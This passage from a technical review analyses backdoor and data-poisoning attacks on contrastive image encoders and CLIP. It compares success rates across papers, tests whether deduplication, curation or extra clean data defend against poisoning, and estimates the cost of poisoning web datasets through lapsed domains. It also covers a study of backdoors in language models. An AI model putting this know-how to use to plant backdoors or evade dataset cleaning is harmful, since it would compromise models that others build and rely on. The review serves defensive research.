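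Instead, they designed their own attack against the defence. They optimised a trigger covering the whole image so that triggered images would cluster together, far from the centre of every class. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time without the defence and 1.0% with it. They attribute the failure to retraining, since a trigger that works on one encoder may not work on another trained from a new random initialisation. BLTO later addressed a similar problem by simulating a victim.

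### Poison built for the first stage

Li and colleagues examined the defence in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, using target images that carried CTRL's ripple. They note that the first two stages reproduce the conditions under which their contrastive attacks already work, so any protection has to come from the third. That stage has to distinguish poisoned images from clean ones by how well the classifier fits their labels. But the poisoned images have correct labels, which leaves the filter little to detect, and the classifier was about as confident on them as on clean target images, with less variation in its confidence.

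Li and colleagues conclude that the defence tends to be ineffective against such attacks. This supports the view that the defence relies on a mismatch between picture and label. The test is incomplete, though, because they compare confidence scores and do not give an attack success rate after the final retraining, which changes the whole network and could weaken the backdoor.

Other experiments suggest that such retraining would help but would not be reliable. In the CTRL paper, training the whole network rather than just the classifier on labelled data reduced the ripple's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 86.3% to 71.7%. When Wang and colleagues did the same with encoders they had poisoned by contrastive selection, the success rate fell from 88.2% to 70.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.5% to 24.6% on ImageNet-100. Neither experiment used the decoupling defence's third stage, which would keep some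 of the poisoned images in the training data.

### Comparing the same poison

The CTRL paper claims that learning with and without labels is "comparably vulnerable", but testing this requires giving both the same poison. The paper's main results include no supervised attack, and CTRL's attack success rate on ImageNet-100 was only 20.4% to 39.2%. Two later papers provide more suitable figures. The table compares supervised training with correct labels to the range across three or four contrastive methods. It also shows the share of the target class that carried the trigger, calculated from the stated dataset sizes.

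| Source | Trigger | Dataset | Share of class marked | Supervised | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Ripple | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 66.7% | 61.5–98.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Ripple | CIFAR-100 | 100% | 99.7% | 82.5–98.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Ripple | ImageNet-100 | 100% | 98.4% | 42.4–48.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Square | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 31.5% | 33.2–53.1% |
| Chen, Gui and colleagues | Square | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 80.9% | 40.1–69.2% |
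| Chen, Gui and colleagues | Square | ImageNet-100 | 50% | 24.8% | 33.9–70.2% |

The two papers disagree about how contrastive learning compares with supervised learning. Li and colleagues found that it resists poisoning about as badly as supervised learning on CIFAR-10 and much better on ImageNet-100. Chen, Gui and colleagues found it less vulnerable than supervised learning on CIFAR-10 and more vulnerable on ImageNet-100.

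The share of the class that carries the trigger may account for much of this. Li and colleagues always poisoned 1% of the data. They describe their ImageNet-100 as having 50,000 training images, 500 per class, so 1% is equal in size to the whole target class. Every training image with the target label then carries the trigger, and a supervised network can learn the label from the trigger alone. On both ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10, the supervised attack was stronger when more of the class was marked. For the square on ImageNet-100, Li and colleagues report a supervised success rate of 84.2%, whereas Chen, Gui and colleagues, who marked half the class, report 24.8%. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues marked a tenth of the class and report 31.5%, while Chen, Gui and colleagues marked half and report 80.9%.

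This does not explain everything, because the papers also differ in the size of the square and how they trained the networks. Li and colleagues trained supervised networks for 20 passes through the data and contrastive ones for 500, to make their accuracy similar. The contrastive figures also vary between experiments. Another experiment in the same paper gives 34.6% to 57.0% for a square of the same size on CIFAR-10. CTRL's ripple reached more than 40% on ImageNet-100 in Li and colleagues' comparison, but between 0.1% and 4.7% in the tests by Chen, Gui and colleagues.

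These comparisons also restrict the supervised attacker to correct labels. The one attack in Li and colleagues' main comparison that used false labels succeeded 96.4% to 99.2% of the time across the three datasets. A neural network generated a different trigger pattern for each image, so the false labels may not account for all of the attack's success. Still, contrastive learning looks about as vulnerable as supervised learning only when the supervised attacker cannot change labels. Training on images alone does prevent the attacker from using false labels, the most dependable method, but training with captions makes that method available again because the attacker can write false captions.

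### When somebody reuses the encoder

People usually train contrastive encoders to reuse them, so it matters how a backdoor behaves on a new task. Li and colleagues trained encoders on poisoned data from CIFAR-10 and fitted classifiers for CIFAR-100, then did the reverse. Because the new task may lack the target class, they measured how much the trigger reduced accuracy.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | Points lost with trigger | CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Points lost with trigger |
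|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 15.1% | 7.9 | 46.7% | 32.4 |
| SimCLR | 30.1% | 26.2 | 53.3% | 35.2 |
| BYOL | 32.1% | 23.4 | 60.7% | 44.3 |
| MoCo | 28.3% | 23.6 | 55.7% | 41.4 |

The contrastive encoders lost more points in every case, partly because their clean accuracy was higher. In the first direction, the trigger removed 73% to 87% of the contrastive encoders' clean accuracy and 52% of the supervised encoder's. In the second direction, the shares were similar, at 66% to 74% for the contrastive encoders and 69% for the supervised one. Neither result suggests that the contrastive encoders resisted the backdoor better.

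### What newer attacks change

The weak results of the first attacks were partly due to their design. Noisy Alignment, the 2025 attack by Chen, Gui and colleagues, succeeded more than half the time on ImageNet-100 even at a poisoning rate of 0.2%. One encoder could also hold several backdoors. With SimSiam and four target classes, each with its own trigger, the success rate was between 92.7% and 94.3%.

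The same approach worked on image-text models. After Chen, Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained SigLIP model with poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded 99.0% of the time. It succeeded 93.1% of the time on a CLIP model they trained from scratch, though that model reached only 16.2% accuracy on clean images.

At the usual 0.5% poisoning rate on ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment has success rates of 64.8% to 97.1%, far above the 24.8% for supervised training on Saha and colleagues' poisoned images. This does not show that contrastive learning is more vulnerable than supervised learning, because Chen, Gui and colleagues designed Noisy Alignment's images around random cropping in contrastive training and did not train a supervised network on them.

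## Whether deduplication or more data protects

Builders of web-scale datasets routinely delete repeated items and add new ones, though neither practice began as a security measure. Deleting repeats might remove poison, because poisoned examples always have something in common. Adding clean data lowers the poison's share of the total. But both practices protect against poisoning less well than their effect on ordinary data would suggest.

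### Exact copies, near copies and similar pictures

The kind of deduplication that takes the least computation looks for exact copies. A program computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if even one pixel changes, and keeps only one file for each code. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) reports that the builders of LAION, a family of open datasets of captioned web images, used an even simpler check and compared the images' web addresses. Two copies of a picture on different sites could therefore both stay in the dataset.

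Near-duplicate removal tries to catch resized, compressed or retouched copies. Perceptual hashing, a common tool for this, gives similar-looking images similar codes. *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (2025), which describes building a Southeast Asian image collection, reports that perceptual hashing did far worse than comparing embeddings. Even the best encoder in that test, SigLIP, had 59% precision, so about four in ten of its matches were not duplicates.

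SemDeDup, the method of Abbas and colleagues, removes images that look different pixel by pixel but have nearly the same content. A pretrained CLIP model embeds every image, and K-means sorts the embeddings into 50,000 clusters. The program then compares images only within their own cluster, which reduces the work for 440 million images from about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ comparisons to 4.6 × 10¹². Two images x and y count as duplicates if

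$$\cos\big(f(x),f(y)\big)\;\geq\;1-\epsilon$$

The program keeps one image from each group of duplicates and deletes the rest. It ignores the captions.

The threshold ε sets how alike two images must be to count as duplicates. At very small values, the matches are mostly copies of one photograph with different margins, crops or colour filters. At larger values, they include separate photographs of similar things, such as two golden retrievers in two parks. In a 440-million-image subset of LAION, 30% of the images had a duplicate at ε = 0.00095 and 50% had one at ε = 0.03. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon.

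Model builders have good reasons to use such a method even if they aren't concerned about poisoning. Abbas and colleagues deleted 37% of the subset without lowering CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, and 50% with a loss of less than half a point. The deduplication took about 110 GPU-hours, compared with 11,541 for training on the full set. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes using the same method to cut a 377-million-image copy of LAION-400M to 199 million with a negligible loss. Nvidia's developers later used a version of it on video and removed about 30% of their training data, according to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025).

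### Which poison each method would catch

Targeted poisoning should be easier to catch, because the attacker repeats one image under many captions. Deduplicating by image alone would leave a single copy, but deduplicating by image and caption together would remove nothing, since the captions differ.

Carlini and Terzis point out that an attacker can defeat that check by adding faint random noise to each copy of the image, and by swapping or adding words in the captions if the builders compare those too. They say these edits do not weaken the attack. In their view, cleaning tools "are not intended to be a security mechanism" and exist only to remove obvious noise.

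Faint noise should not get copies of an image past SemDeDup, because it barely changes the image's embedding in a good encoder. SemDeDup also ignores captions, so it would treat all the copies as one image. An attacker would have to alter the copies so that the encoder used for cleaning gives them dissimilar embeddings. Carlini and Terzis argue that evasion will always be feasible, because small, carefully computed changes to an image can cause errors in any known image model. They do not test this against a tool that compares embeddings, and the altered copies would still have to teach the victim's encoder about the one image the attacker is targeting.

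Backdoor poison is much harder to detect. The photographs are all different and share only the patch, which at 16 by 16 pixels covers about 0.5% of a 224-by-224 image, so no hashes will match. The embeddings are also far apart. Two ordinary images in Carlini and Terzis's model have an average similarity of about 0.1, while SemDeDup at ε = 0.03 requires 0.97 to treat two images as duplicates.

Deduplication would still miss the patched images even if the cleaning encoder had learned the backdoor. The encoder could learn it, since Abbas and colleagues took some of their embeddings from a CLIP model trained on the same dataset they were cleaning. In Carlini and Terzis's backdoored model, triggered images have an average similarity of 0.78. To match a typical pair, ε would have to be about 0.22, which would probably also delete a great many ordinary pictures of similar things. Outlier detectors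 can find the triggered images because they do not require images to be nearly identical.

An attacker might also stamp the patch on popular pictures that the dataset already contains. In the unpoisoned CLIP model that Bansal and colleagues trained, an image and its patched copy had an average similarity of about 0.80, so deduplication with a threshold of 0.97 would usually keep both. A stronger encoder might place them close enough to count as duplicates, and the outcome would then depend on which copy the program keeps. By default, SemDeDup keeps the image least similar to the centre of its cluster. Among several copies of one photograph, that could easily be the patched copy, and deduplication would then delete the clean ones.

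Changing which copies are kept barely lowers accuracy. When Abbas and colleagues cut the dataset to 40% of its size, keeping the most typical copies gave 66.73% accuracy, compared with 66.90% for the default rule.

Deduplication looks more promising against accidental backdoors. If many of the 798 birthday cake pictures in Conceptual Captions are variations on one stock image, SemDeDup would leave only a few, perhaps too few for an encoder to learn a trigger from. Huang and colleagues, who found these pictures, did not try deduplicating them.

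### Missing tests

All of this is inferred from how the tools work. Abbas and colleagues measured accuracy and training speed on data they had not poisoned, and they say their work does not "address removal of bad or misleading data". No one appears to have published a comparison of contrastive encoders trained on the same poisoned dataset with and without deduplication.

The closest test of deduplication is in *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), which studies models that look up images and text in a database before they answer a question. The attacker adds false entries to the database, and the defender deletes entries whose images have matching hashes. This defense had no effect on an attack that used freshly generated images, because every image was unique and there were no duplicates to delete. The model still gave the attacker's answer 94% of the time on one benchmark and 88% on another. The result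 confirms the weakness of exact matching, but it doesn't test deduplication of training data, because the model never trained on the poison.

Some datasets are curated much more heavily. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how Meta built DINOv2's training set. Meta started with about 1.2 billion web images, removed near-duplicates, and kept images whose embeddings were close to those of trusted collections such as ImageNet, which left 142 million. A Rottweiler photograph with a small patch would probably get through, because it isn't a copy of another image and it resembles the Rottweiler photographs in the trusted collections. Nobody seems to have tested this by poisoning the raw images and checking which ones remain after curation. Gupta and Passerone treat automated curation as a point where poisoned data can enter,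 and they propose adding a separate classifier trained to recognise poisoned images.

Curation can also raise the poison's share. If a dataset has P poisoned images and N clean ones, and the program deletes a fraction d of the clean images but none of the poisoned ones, the poisoning rate changes as follows:

$$\frac{P}{P+N}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{P}{P+(1-d)N}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{1-d}\cdot\frac{P}{P+N}$$

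Deleting half of the clean images doubles the poisoning rate. Curation as severe as DINOv2's would multiply it by more than eight if all the poisoned images survived. The higher rate helps the attacker only if a backdoor needs a certain share of the data rather than a certain number of examples.

### A fixed number of poisoned pairs

Carlini and Terzis tested whether more clean data protects a model by fixing the number of poisoned pairs at 300 or 75 and varying the amount of clean data. Training on larger datasets would have cost too much, so they used subsets of Conceptual Captions and trained eight CLIP models for each setting. They always placed the patch in the same corner of the image.

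| Training pairs | Rate with 300 poisoned | Backdoor | Rate with 75 poisoned | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.6% | strong | 0.15% | strong |
| 1 million | 0.03% | strong | 0.0075% | strong |
| 2 million | 0.015% | strong | 0.00375% | weaker |
| 3 million | 0.01% | strong | 0.0025% | weaker |

With 300 poisoned pairs, a 60-fold increase in the data made no significant difference. Carlini and Terzis suggest that once there are enough poisoned pairs, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

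The results fit that suggestion, but they fit a threshold in the poisoning rate equally well. Every setting with a rate of 0.0075% or more gave a strong backdoor, and both settings at 0.00375% or less gave a weaker one. In the attack with 300 pairs, the rate never went below 0.01%. If the rate determines whether the attack works, 300 pairs would start to fail between 4 and 8 million training pairs, just beyond the largest dataset in the experiment.

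The measure adds some uncertainty. Carlini and Terzis describe these results as success rates, but they measured the backdoor z-score, which can be high even when triggered images are not classified as the target class. This is a particular concern at 50,000 pairs, because an encoder trained on so few will recognise few objects. The attack still had some effect in the "weaker" results. With 75 poisoned pairs in three million, the z-score was 2.5, about half its usual level.

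The number of poisoned pairs may matter more than their share of the dataset. The encoder trains on each poisoned pair once per pass through the data, so 300 pairs give 9,000 exposures over 30 passes, however much clean data there is. Clean photographs almost never contain the checkerboard, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor, as Bansal and colleagues found when they continued ordinary CLIP training on clean pairs.

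The number of poisoned pairs cannot be all that matters, though, because 75 worked in a dataset of one million pairs and lost strength in one of two million. When an encoder trains on three million pairs in batches of 1,024, about one batch in 40 contains one of those 75. Between those batches, the encoder may partly lose what it learned from the poisoned pairs, or the other pairs may dominate the updates. The cut-off also varies with the training recipe and the captions, since Bansal and colleagues' attack still worked well with 75 poisoned pairs in three million.

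Deduplication could therefore help the attacker near the cut-off where poisoning stops working. If 75 poisoned pairs are too few to work among two million, deleting half of the clean pairs brings the dataset back to a size at which 75 were enough.

### The same rate in larger datasets

Huang and colleagues varied the dataset while keeping the poisoning rate fixed. Besides their 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, they used Conceptual 12M, with about 12 million pairs, and RedCaps, a collection of similar size from Reddit. All the encoders in this comparison were ResNet-50s.

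| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Conceptual Captions | Conceptual 12M | RedCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false captions | 0.01% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.9% |
| Patch, true captions | 0.07% | 95.0% | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| Colour filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 99.3% | 85.4% |
| Slight warp | 0.1% | 83.8% | 92.3% | 35.8% |
| Transparent overlay | 0.1% | 75.9% | 96.0% | 98.3% |
| Periodic pattern | 0.1% | 67.3% | 61.7% | 97.9% |

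At a fixed poisoning rate, the larger datasets contain about five times as many poisoned pairs, or roughly 1,200 instead of 230 for the patch with false captions. If only the poisoning rate mattered, the attacks' success rates should have stayed about the same. Several rose, as one would expect if the number of poisoned pairs matters too, but the warp did much worse on RedCaps and the periodic pattern did slightly worse on Conceptual 12M. The encoders trained on more data were also more accurate, which might make a trigger easier to learn. The table shows that a larger dataset does not protect against an attacker who poisons the same fraction of it, but not how an attacker with a fixed number of poisoned pairs would do.

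Carlini and Terzis's targeted poisoning results look worse for the attacker. When they paired a single image with three false captions among the three million pairs of Conceptual Captions, zero-shot classifiers assigned that image to the attacker's chosen class 40% of the time. They note that an earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, which uses both labelled and unlabelled data, needed a poisoning rate 1,000 times higher. They then tried their attack on 15 million pairs from YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, and write that poisoning a model trained on it "isn't much harder".

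Their example does not support this very well. With 15 poisoned pairs in the 15 million, the poisoning rate was still 0.0001% and there were five times as many poisoned pairs, yet the attack's success rate fell from 40% to 20%. It should have stayed at 40% if it depended mainly on the poisoning rate, and risen if it depended mainly on the number of poisoned pairs.

The gap may be partly chance. If each figure comes from 32 models, they correspond to about 13 and 6 successes, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The datasets also differ in more than size. The target images came from Conceptual Captions both times, so they may have been less typical of the Flickr photographs. A fair test would use random subsets of different sizes from one large dataset and count the poisoned pairs needed to reach a given success rate in each.

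### Larger models

People usually train larger models on larger datasets, and larger models may be easier to backdoor. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models of different sizes on poisoned data, again eight of each size. Models with a million parameters never acquired the backdoor. Those with five million had z-scores that ranged from 0.3 to 5.4 across runs. Those with 30 million always acquired it, with scores between 5.1 and 5.9.

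A small network may lack the capacity to learn a rare pattern unrelated to the rest of the data. If so, when a developer trains a larger model on a larger dataset, the model's added capacity would offset some of the dilution of the attacker's examples. Carlini and Terzis varied model size and dataset size separately, so their results don't show how the two effects combine.

An encoder's vulnerability depends on more than its size. The vision transformer that Huang and colleagues tested has more parameters than their ResNet-50 but was often harder to backdoor. For the patch with false captions, a rough search for the lowest poisoning rate that worked led them to use 0.1% for the transformer and 0.01% for the ResNet. At equal rates, the warp succeeded 12.2% of the time on the transformer and 83.8% on the ResNet. The periodic pattern was more successful on the transformer, at 82.9% compared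 with 67.3%. The transformer was also slightly less accurate on clean images. Vision transformers tend to need a lot of data, and one that has learned little about bananas may also be slow to associate a patch with them. Carlini and Terzis's larger models were more accurate than their smaller ones, so their results may reflect accuracy as much as size.

### Training without captions

Image-only attacks have needed a much larger share of the data. Saha and colleagues repeated their attack on MoCo v2 at several poisoning rates on ImageNet-100. At 0.05%, or about 65 poisoned images, there were hardly more false positives than with a clean encoder. That rate is five times the one at which Carlini and Terzis's attack worked half the time, but it amounts to only about a fifth as many poisoned examples. The gap between the two kinds of training is thus much narrower in number of examples than in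 poisoning rate.

Saha and colleagues suggest that a few hundred poisoned images might be enough to backdoor a model trained on a much larger dataset. Their own experiments allow a rough check. They poisoned 1% of ImageNet-100 in one experiment and 0.1% of the full ImageNet in another, which in both cases meant marking about 1,300 images, every training image of the target class. The experiments differ only in the amount of other data, which is ten times larger in the full ImageNet. The classifier assigned 34% of non-target test images to the target class with ImageNet-100, but only 2% with the full ImageNet.

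Much of that fall probably comes from the finer classes of the full ImageNet, where the trigger also caused images to be classified as other breeds of dog. Accuracy on triggered images is a fairer measure because it counts every kind of mistake. The backdoor lowered it from 47.0% to 31.8% on ImageNet-100, a loss of about a third, and from 25.1% to 19.5% on the full ImageNet, just over a fifth. The effect of 1,300 marked images shrank when they were diluted in ten times as much data, but it did not disappear. However, the full ImageNet figure comes from one target, while the ImageNet-100 figure is an average.

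The contrastive loss gives some reason to think the number of poisoned images matters here too, because a rare square is a better cue for matching two views than a common one. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, hundreds of MoCo v2's negatives contain the square, so it only narrows down which image is the match. At 0.0005%, most sets of negatives would not contain it at all, and the square alone would identify the match. The square would appear less often in training, but using it would lower the loss more each time.

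On the other hand, Saha and colleagues marked at least half of the target class's images in their main experiments. A web collection may contain hundreds of thousands of dog pictures, and an attacker could mark only a tiny fraction of them. An encoder might then learn the square as a feature of those particular pictures, without linking it to dogs in general. Noisy Alignment still worked when only 0.2% of ImageNet-100 was poisoned, but that is about 260 images, or a fifth of the class.

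### From three million pairs to 400 million

OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million pairs. An attacker who had to poison 0.01% of them would need 40,000 pairs. If 300 were enough, they would make up 0.000075% of the data and be 133 times as diluted as in Carlini and Terzis's largest experiment with a fixed number of poisoned pairs.

If the observed cut-off is a poisoning rate, it lies between 0.00375% and 0.0075%, or 15,000 to 30,000 pairs in CLIP's dataset of 400 million. If it is a fixed number of poisoned pairs, a few hundred might be enough. The two estimates agree for a dataset of three million pairs but differ by a factor of about 50 to 100 for CLIP's.

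No published experiment seems to have trained a CLIP model from scratch on hundreds of millions of pairs with a known amount of poison. The targeted attack on YFCC, with 15 million pairs, is the largest of the pretraining experiments described here. Bansal and colleagues and Singh and colleagues backdoored OpenAI's own models, but they added the poison in a short period of further training. Their results show that a model of this quality can learn a backdoor, but not how many poisoned pairs it would have taken among the original 400 million.

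Batch size makes the extrapolation harder still. CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 pairs, so about one batch in 40 would contain one of 300 poisoned pairs. The rate is about the same with 75 poisoned pairs in three million and batches of 1,024. But a poisoned pair in a CLIP batch would be alongside 32 times as many other pairs, so it would contribute a much smaller share of the average loss.

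Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran a larger, parallel experiment on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor each model, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

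This makes the number reading more plausible for CLIP, but it still needs to be tested there. Language models learn to predict the next word, whereas CLIP learns by comparing examples within a batch. Producing gibberish is also a simpler behaviour than moving every triggered image to one concept. Finally, the language models grew along with their data, so greater capacity may have offset the dilution.

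### What it costs to place the poison

Posting pictures online and waiting for a scraping program is easy, but the poisoned pictures then have to pass whatever cleaning the dataset's builders apply. For captioned data, deduplication may be a smaller obstacle than caption filtering. LAION's builders also used a CLIP model to score how well each image matched its caption, and discarded pairs with a similarity of 0.28 or less. A photograph of a boat with a caption about basketball should usually fail that test. A patched photograph of a banana with a true caption should pass, though Huang and colleagues used a poisoning rate seven times higher for that version of the attack.

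An attacker who buys lapsed domains avoids these checks, because the builders deduplicated and scored the original images, not the attacker's replacements. Only cleaning after the download can catch them. If the list included a hash of each original image, downloaders could detect the change, but they would also reject images that a website had only resized.

The method is cheap. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* estimates that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, another large captioned dataset, cost 60 US dollars in 2022. Huang and colleagues cite the same paper but give the cost as 10 dollars, and they say that controlling 0.1% would cost 10,000 dollars. With either figure for 0.01%, the price rises much faster than the amount of data, presumably because the cheapest domains with many images run out.

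For LAION-400M, 0.01% is 40,000 pairs, more than the 15,000 to 30,000 the attack would need if its success depends on the poisoning rate. The price therefore gives little protection, whether the rate or the number of poisoned pairs matters.

The captions are a greater limitation, because the buyer of a domain cannot change them. If one caption in a thousand mentions basketball, only about 40 of 40,000 addresses would be useful. The attacker would need to find domains that specialise in basketball or choose a target that suits the available captions.

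Image-only training ignores captions, so it would not have this limitation, but the poisoning rates that have worked are much higher. Noisy Alignment still succeeded more than half the time at a rate of 0.2%, which would mean 284,000 poisoned images in a collection of 142 million. Buying enough domains to reach that share would cost well over $10,000, by Huang and colleagues' figures. If a few hundred marked images are enough regardless of the collection's size, as Saha and colleagues suggest, the cost would be trivial.
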